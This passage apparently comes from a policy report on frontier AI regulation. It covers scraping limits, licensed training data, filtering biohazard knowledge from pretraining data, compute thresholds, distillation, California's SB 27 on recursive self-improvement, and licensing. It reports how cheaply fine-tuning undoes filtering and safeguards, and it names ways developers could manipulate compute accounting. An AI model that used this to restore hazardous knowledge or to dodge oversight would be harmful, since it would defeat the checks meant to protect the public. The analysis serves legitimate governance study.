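| Google Search | 1.0% |

These numbers only partly support the entrenchment argument. Site owners tend to bar the best-known crawlers, so OpenAI lost access to about five times as much text as Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, did. But Google's search crawler was allowed almost everywhere. Academics lost access too, since sites barred Common Crawl as often as Anthropic, and some owners shut out all crawlers with a single wildcard rule.

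The Current reports that eight in ten of the top American and British news sites block at least one AI training crawler. The Guardian and The New York Times have also started to restrict the Internet Archive because of concerns about AI. Even so, TollBit measured 20% more scraping in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before. A newcomer that respects robots.txt loses text that rivals that ignore it still collect.

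### Training on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether a developer could do without unlicensed web text. They built the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it. The text comes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. License labels on the web are often wrong, so the team left out sources whose labels it could not trust and checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand.

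The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model outperformed models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama model, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong on code and academic knowledge but weaker on common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports. The 2-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2.

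In a cleaner comparison of the data, the team trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The Common Pile beat every other openly licensed collection, but FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of scraped text, did best on most tests.

The larger problem is quantity. Even the run of 1 trillion tokens went through some sources about six times, and the longer run went through some of them up to 16 times, which probably brought diminishing returns. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, was well ahead on most benchmarks. Scraped data alone doesn't explain that gap, because Qwen3 also had a training budget 18 to 36 times as large. But the Common Pile is far too small to support a run of that length without extreme repetition.

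The results are encouraging for a newcomer who wants a useful small model, but much less so for one who wants to reach the frontier. In mid-2025, open text was enough to match what Meta had released in 2023. At $4 an hour per chip, the shorter run's computing would cost very roughly $140,000, a small fraction of what News Corp's license is worth. Even this project depended partly on crawling, since some of its text came from openly licensed pages in Common Crawl.

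### Scarcer data as a brake on capabilities

Scraping limits might also reduce risk by slowing AI development. Language models improve fairly predictably as developers add parameters, text and computing power. If text runs short, more computing power brings smaller gains, giving regulators and safety researchers more time to prepare. Longpre and colleagues, who were not arguing for a slowdown, expected restrictions to "severely hamper" data scaling if developers respected them or courts enforced them.

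A formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gives a rough idea of the effect. It estimates a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, as

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, halving the text raises the last term from about 0.066 to 0.080. The developer could cancel out the increase by making the model about 1.9 times as large. Because this larger model would train on half as much text, it would need slightly less training compute in total, though it would cost more to run. The formula is several years old and treats all text as equally useful. Still, it suggests that a well-funded developer could work around even a large cut in data.

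Developers can also make training material, including synthetic data, which is text that existing models generate. Careless use of synthetic data can degrade a model, so developers select the best of it and mix it with human writing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that scored well. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and it depends more on good problems than on new web pages. Both methods are easiest for a company that already has a strong model and plenty of chips. A scraping limit might therefore slow a start-up more than the frontier developers whose models cause the most concern.

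An American law could reach companies that do business in the United States, but it would be hard to enforce against a laboratory in China that copied the same pages and published its model's weights. It would also leave the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining in place.

Even if a scraping limit slowed progress, it would do so indiscriminately, and it might withhold the wrong text. News sites, forums and social media account for most of the new restrictions, and they contain little laboratory biology. Scientific papers contain far more of it and often carry open licenses. The Common Pile includes medical papers from PubMed Central, and academic knowledge was one of the Comma models' strengths. A developer restricted to licensed text could therefore still train on a good deal of virology.

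### Removing hazardous material from the data

A more direct approach is to collect the data as usual and delete the dangerous parts before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text related to dual-use biology, which can help both medicine and weapons development.

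The filter flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, one version added a small classifier that checked the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The researchers tested the models with questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the harder format, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss of unrelated abilities.

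O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps.

That resistance is large compared with other methods but costs little to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text could undo the filter for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text may be the main obstacle, since the datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to build. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but nobody has established how much of it an attacker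 would need.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiments on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored this ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79.

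Newer methods make filtering stronger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared deleting individual words and phrases with deleting whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. When they deleted words and phrases, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they deleted whole documents, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

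Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover as one trained with filtering alone. This was still just 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train it. The data for this fine-tuning attack came from the medical section of the Common Pile, which anyone can download.

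Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract along with each question, the filtered models answered well. An attacker could do the same by connecting a model to a search engine, although a person with that search engine could find the paper without the model. A model with no background in biology might search badly, as a human novice does. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), nobody had directly tested this in large models.

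The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. It may therefore help more against weapons than against loss of control, which depends on how a model behaves as well as what it knows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that filters also make mistakes and struggle with the internet's many languages.

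Developers who filter training data need to remove enough to reduce the danger without making the model less useful to doctors and biologists. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering eliminated a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities and preserved its useful ones.

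Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering training data "a blunt instrument," because a developer that wants one version for vetted virologists and another for the public has to train two models. Anthropic and its research partner, AE Studio, confined knowledge of each hazardous subject to a removable part of a single model. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting that part worked about as well as filtering, but Anthropic has not used the technique in its products.

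Filtering is clearly better for competition than scraping limits because a small developer can do it without a license or a publisher's consent. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, and their full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour.

None of the scraping bills would require developers to filter hazardous material, and outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly companies do it voluntarily. OpenAI says it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model. But in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's coauthors, called AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data, which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

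## Compute thresholds: how training compute is counted and where the lines are drawn

Unlike the scraping rules, most licensing and audit proposals exempt developers whose models fall below a compute threshold. Which developers would have to comply therefore depends largely on where lawmakers set the threshold and how developers count training compute.

### Why regulators chose compute

Developers release far more models than any regulator could test for dangerous capabilities, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Regulators can use training compute as an earlier indicator. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out that every model needs compute, that the amount can be measured objectively, and that developers can estimate it before training and verify it afterward.

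Compute has also tracked capability fairly well, since it grows with parameters and training tokens, the two quantities in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula. But particular abilities are harder to predict, and two models of the same size can carry very different risks.

A frontier run is hard to hide because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after California's governor vetoed a bill that used a compute threshold, calls it hard to imagine that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it. That seems right for a company with American offices and investors, but it is less reassuring about a foreign laboratory, which may have no duty to report to the federal or California government.

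Transformer and Pistillo et al. both propose that governments use compute only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would have to test their models, and any restrictions would depend on the results.

### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

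The word "active" matters for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold common in the United States. Yet the model performed about as well as leading closed models of its time on many benchmarks. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold.

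A developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed the chips reached. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main run. At a maximum of roughly 10^15 operations per second per chip, the hardware could have done 9.6 × 10^24 operations, so the two methods agree if the chips ran at about a third of their maximum speed.

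At DeepSeek's efficiency and $4 per chip-hour, reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold would cost about $32 million, and reaching the 10^26 threshold about $320 million. The larger run would take about 37,000 chips three months. Newer chips can do the same work for less.

Outsiders have a harder time estimating the training compute of closed models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, uses parameter and token counts or hardware details where it can find them. Otherwise, it estimates compute from benchmark results, which is much less certain.

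### The lines in law and in proposals

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The law firm Paul Weiss quotes the Act as defining these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The developer can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

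A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and must supply its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Commission's guidelines on these rules are not legally binding, as its *General FAQ* states, but they set out how it intends to enforce the Act.

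In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, began with the same 10^26 threshold. The version that the legislature passed covered only models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million. At the prices above, the cost test would have excluded nobody at first, but a run of 10^26 would have dropped out of the law once its cost fell to $100 million or less.

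The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to fully shut down a model before they began training it. The bill also provided for annual audits and for incident reports within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers.

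Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected in part that a threshold based on cost and computation does not reflect a system's actual risks, and that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous.

The state tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), keeps the 10^26 threshold but divides developers by revenue. Any developer above the threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer," one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

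The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million and removed a power to adjust the definition, according to the committee's analysis of the later text. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. Congress has not yet enacted its own threshold, though the FRONTIER Act would sort developers into tiers.

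People who want to halt frontier development propose much lower thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22, limits low enough to affect universities. The agreement would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop but took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The 1-trillion-token Comma model, at 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, would have needed monitoring, as would the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to study data filtering, at about 2.3 × 10^22.

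| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Added test | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None; the developer can contest the presumption | Notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Law |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence models | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Compute cost over $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | Shutdown capability and safety protocol before training; annual audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
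| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | Law |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Company size; revenue over $500 million in New York | Safety frameworks and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Enacted; in effect from January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 1 | 10^25 | Extra duties for large developers | State-assigned evaluators; emergency orders to suspend a model | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
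| California SB 27 | 10^25 | Over $1 billion a year spent on frontier research and development | Monthly compute reports; a cap on research compute; a delay before internal use | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
| Draft agreement to halt development | 10^24; monitoring from 10^22 | None | Prohibition above the higher line | Proposal |

### How many models are above each line

By May 2026, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Based on the trend at the time, it projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

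Every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25, so if the projection for 2027 is even roughly right, the count of 33 is now much too low. It was probably low to begin with, since companies often keep training details secret. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by the research organization GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

Fewer companies than models will cross the line, because a leading company may release several such models in a year. Even so, a well-funded start-up can now afford to train a model at the EU line, which was once at the limit of what anyone could train. The bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress uses a threshold of 10^25. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, warns that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech,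 Sacks Warns* (2026). Most of Silicon Valley adapts other companies' models and will not spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run soon. But Sacks is right that a fixed line will cover more companies as prices fall.

### California's bill to cap research compute

On November 18, 2026, the Newsom administration recommended that California be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the plan also included independent testing and emergency shutdowns. On December 7, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor.

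SB 27 uses compute differently from the earlier laws. A 10^25 line helps decide which companies the bill covers, but the limit applies to how a company divides all its computing power. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin on April 1, 2027. The first would cap the percentage of a company's compute that goes to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The second is a waiting period after a model's weights last change, during which the company could test the model or sell access to it but could not use it to automate research on its successors. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

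A company would fall under these limits if it had trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker expects this to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the limits every quarter. It could also require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on reducing risk. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options.

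Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among safety work, research and customers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) and White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* both describe the reports as subject to independent verification. But Lifland and colleagues find that verification would not start until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator would have no auditing power of its own in the meantime.

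Lifland and colleagues support the bill, want to slow AI development and have advised one of its sponsors, but they also criticize it. They are most worried about the exemption for models below 10^25 operations. A company could do its research with smaller models, which improve quickly, and so avoid much of the cap and the delay. They also object that each company could choose how to count its operations, so one with several kinds of chip could divide work among them to make its research share look as small as possible.

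A percentage cap also affects companies unequally. Under a 40% cap, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 of them for research and one with 100,000 could use 40,000, so the larger company would keep its lead. A laboratory with few customers would have to find more, do more safety work or leave chips idle.

Newcomers too small for the bill to cover would be better off, because they could use the large companies' latest models for research without delay. Lifland and colleagues see this as a loophole, since the results might get back to the large companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill and argues that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, contrary to the usual charge of regulatory capture. That seems a fair answer to the charge for this bill, as far as small rivals are concerned.

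Other bills in the same package go further. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would lower the threshold in SB 53 from 10^26 to 10^25, by Mowshowitz's reading. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary one on self-improving AI. The legislature has not yet considered any of these bills, and Congress could override them. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek.

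### Compute spent when people use a model

A training threshold does not count compute used after training. This mattered little when models answered at once, but reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), work through long chains of intermediate steps and give better answers when they run for longer.

Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 7.4 × 10^10 for DeepSeek-V3. A 500-token answer takes 3.7 × 10^13 operations, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning requires 100 times as many. A user could also run thousands of copies and keep the best result. The model's training compute is the same in every case.

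SB 53 addresses part of the problem by counting the compute used for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, and for other changes the developer makes after the first training run. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used to run a model, but this has no single value because each user decides how long to run it. If the weights are open, the developer may never find out how much compute users use. A better fix is to test models with ample compute for reasoning and repeated attempts, since a determined attacker would use them that way.

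### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The new model gains some of the stronger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

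On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. On either account, a distilled model is more capable than its own training compute suggests.

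The AI Act counts the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but this adds little. Generating a trillion tokens with a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 7.4 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the original model's compute also counts in determining whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

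These repairs work for a company that distills its own model, because it knows where the model came from and how large the original was. A company that secretly distills a rival's model won't disclose it, and may not know how much compute the rival used. The rival can look for accounts that send suspiciously many queries, but a regulator who sees only the finished model would struggle to prove distillation.

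### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Changing what a finished model will do takes very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore biology knowledge that had been filtered out used about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of the EU threshold.

Lawmakers have mostly tried to define how much fine-tuning makes someone responsible for a new model. SB 1047 would have set the line at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the law's threshold. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a frontier model would therefore seem to fall outside the law, even though the model is above the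 threshold.

These rules protect small developers by exempting modifications that take little compute, including dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because even very little fine-tuning can remove a safeguard. A rule could instead require the original developer to test how its model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, which would put the work on the company that can best afford it.

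### Cheaper algorithms and a moving frontier

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2025 would take 10^25 FLOP by about April 2027, and progress may well have sped up since the estimate. Lifland and colleagues think a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat larger models from several months earlier.

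A regulator worried about a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, should therefore lower the threshold over time, while one who wants to cover only the frontier should raise it because the largest training runs keep growing. No fixed threshold can serve both aims. Transformer's article acknowledges this problem but sets it aside because it focuses on catching dangerous capabilities when they first appear.

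A relative threshold works better than a fixed one for covering only the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. However, a developer could not be sure in advance whether it would be covered, because that would depend partly on the size of its competitors' training runs.

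Most laws rely on reviews to keep their thresholds current. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its definition from 2027, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. SB 53 is weaker, since the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, with its first report due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law applies to them, and whether outsiders could verify it. The choice of which companies to cover will shape the state's approach for years, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice.

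Early drafts of SB 1047 tried to account for more efficient algorithms by also covering models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge," and it brings back the difficulty of measuring performance, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

### Disputes over what counts

Developers often run thousands of small experiments before a large run and abandon some large runs halfway. They may also merge several models into one or train a new model on the outputs of an old one. A law that counts more of this compute is harder to avoid by splitting the work into pieces, but it requires developers to keep more records. SB 53 counts the original run and later modifications but does not mention failed experiments. The AI Act counts compute used before release for work intended to enhance the model's capabilities.

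Even the basic unit is debatable, because an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers but takes less hardware and energy. For a single training run, this matters only near the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 would stay below 10^26 operations even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. It matters much more under SB 27, where a few percentage points could decide whether a company had broken the law. Requiring all developers to use the same counting method would remove most of the room for manipulation.

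Some people also worry that developers could hide the size of a training run by spreading it over many sites. Developers would still have to buy or rent the same number of chips, so a regulator could check a company's purchases and cloud bills instead of looking for one large data center.

### Measuring capabilities directly

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 points toward a capability threshold, under which duties begin when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of its training compute. Such a rule would cover a dangerous model even if it was distilled or small and efficient, and would exempt a large model that turned out to be harmless.

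Someone would first have to define the capability precisely enough to test. For example, "substantially raises the chance that a person with basic scientific training completes these laboratory steps" is closer to a testable definition than "can help make a biological weapon." Evaluators would then choose tests, usually starting with sets of expert questions and moving on to practical tasks. They would turn off the model's safeguards and give it search tools and many attempts, because a weaker test might miss what an attacker could get out of it. They would then compare the result with a threshold set beforehand, such as a human expert's score.

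The most direct evidence comes from a trial in which some novices use the model and others have only ordinary internet access. Such trials need many people. If 6 of 20 novices complete a harmless stand-in task with the model and 2 of 20 do so without it, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 44, so the model might have made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 12 to 28. A trial of that size takes months, and by then the developer may have a newer model.

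Transformer objects that without a compute filter every new model would need expensive tests, which would be a "death knell" for many start-ups. This is too pessimistic if all models first take a cheap automated test and only those that do well go on to the costly trials. But someone would still have to choose the test questions, keep them secret and update them. And since nobody can test a model before training it, a license to begin a training run would still have to depend on compute or a forecast of the model's abilities.

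The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2028, even if better models mean it no longer meets the definition. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds in their safety frameworks and assess their models against them. This uses the developers' expertise, but they can reduce their work by setting lenient thresholds.

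### Rules that attach to companies

The other alternative is to regulate the developer as a whole. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules should apply to companies that do a great deal of frontier AI research, whatever the size of a particular model. Much of the risk comes from what a company does across many models, including how it protects their weights and uses them internally before release. A company-based rule covers these activities without a new calculation for every model. Accountants already know how to audit revenue and, with more difficulty, research spending.

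Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and remain outside SB 53's fuller duties. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that grew quickly would also have up to a year before those duties applied. But SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid those duties by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

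A test based on research spending, as in SB 27, would cover the well-funded start-up. But SB 27 counts only spending on models above 10^25, and Lifland and colleagues fear that companies could stay under $1 billion by doing enough of their work on smaller models. Counting all AI research spending would prevent that, but it would also cover some large firms that do no frontier work.

Thresholds based on revenue or spending would miss a small firm with a dangerous specialized model. A company could build something like Maiwald and colleagues' protein models with few staff and no customers. Of the American measures, only Biden's order set a separate threshold for biology, which covered models trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequences. No federal rule has replaced it since the order was revoked.

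## Licensing: how permission to train or release a model would work

A compute threshold determines only which models a law covers. Licensing is the strictest requirement a law can place on those models, because the developer must wait for an official's approval before training or releasing them. Most other rules let the developer proceed once it has filed the required documents or finished its tests.

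### From application to appeal

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, use it internally to write research code, and then sell access to it. Lawmakers could require a license before any of these steps.

Before training, the company would have no model to test, so it could file only a plan covering how much compute it expects to use, how it will protect the weights from theft and when it will pause to check for dangerous abilities. Test results from its previous model would be the best available evidence about the new one. Before using the new model internally, the company could submit that model's own test results, along with an account of what the model can access on the company's network and who monitors it. An application to release the model would also need evidence that the safeguards hold up when outsiders try to get around them.

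The developer knows the model best but has the most reason to test it leniently. Government evaluators don't have that motive, but there may be too few of them. Private evaluators depend on fees from whoever hires them.

The regulator also needs a standard for judging the results. It could set a fixed limit, such as no meaningful help with a given list of laboratory steps, or compare the model with what people can already do without it. It could also require particular precautions, such as a certain level of security, without measuring the remaining risk.

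An approval would usually carry conditions. The Denver company might have to restrict some biology features to vetted customers, report incidents and let inspectors return. Developers change their models often, so the license must also specify which changes need fresh approval. If every change needed it, a company might leave a known flaw in place for months to avoid reapplying. But without any such requirement, a company could get a weak version approved and then make it more capable.

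A company that was refused a license would want to know the reasons, have a chance to fix the problem, and be able to appeal to someone other than the official who made the decision. It could then go to court. American judges reviewing an agency's technical decision generally ask whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably. They would not rerun the tests, so a mistaken refusal could be hard to overturn.

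### How a license differs from other controls

These rules are easiest to tell apart by what a developer can do if the government does nothing. Under a registration rule, such as the EU's requirement to notify the Commission of a model above its threshold, the developer can proceed after filing the notice. Under a mandatory testing rule, it can proceed after completing the tests. If officials have a power to block, the developer can proceed unless they object. A license is the only one of the four that requires the developer to wait for approval.

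American drug law uses both of the stricter methods. A company that wants to start human trials of a drug files an application and may begin after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. It needs the agency's approval to sell the drug.

The difference between requiring a license and giving regulators a power to block matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for AI. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help a novice build a weapon. Given such evidence, a model that needed a license might be kept off the market, but the same model might go on sale if regulators only had the power to block it.

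Proposals also differ in how easily the government could block a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under the bill that Anthropic circulated, Stanciuc reports, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

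A shutdown power applies later than a license to train or release a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order could stop an attack running on the company's own servers, but it could not recover stolen weights or undo the creation of a pathogen.

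### Earlier licensing proposals

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published one of the most complete licensing schemes in April 2024. Its model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems into four levels of concern, with initial thresholds mainly at 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. Developers of high-concern systems would have needed permits both to train and to release them, while developers of systems one level down, such as DeepSeek-V3, would mostly have had to report on their work. Developers of narrow tools, such as fraud-detection software, could have filed a short form to get a quick exemption. The proposal never became a bill in Congress.

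In the same month, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* limits the plan to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Developers would have needed a license to release a new frontier model. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which followed on December 19, replaced the license with a power to block releases.

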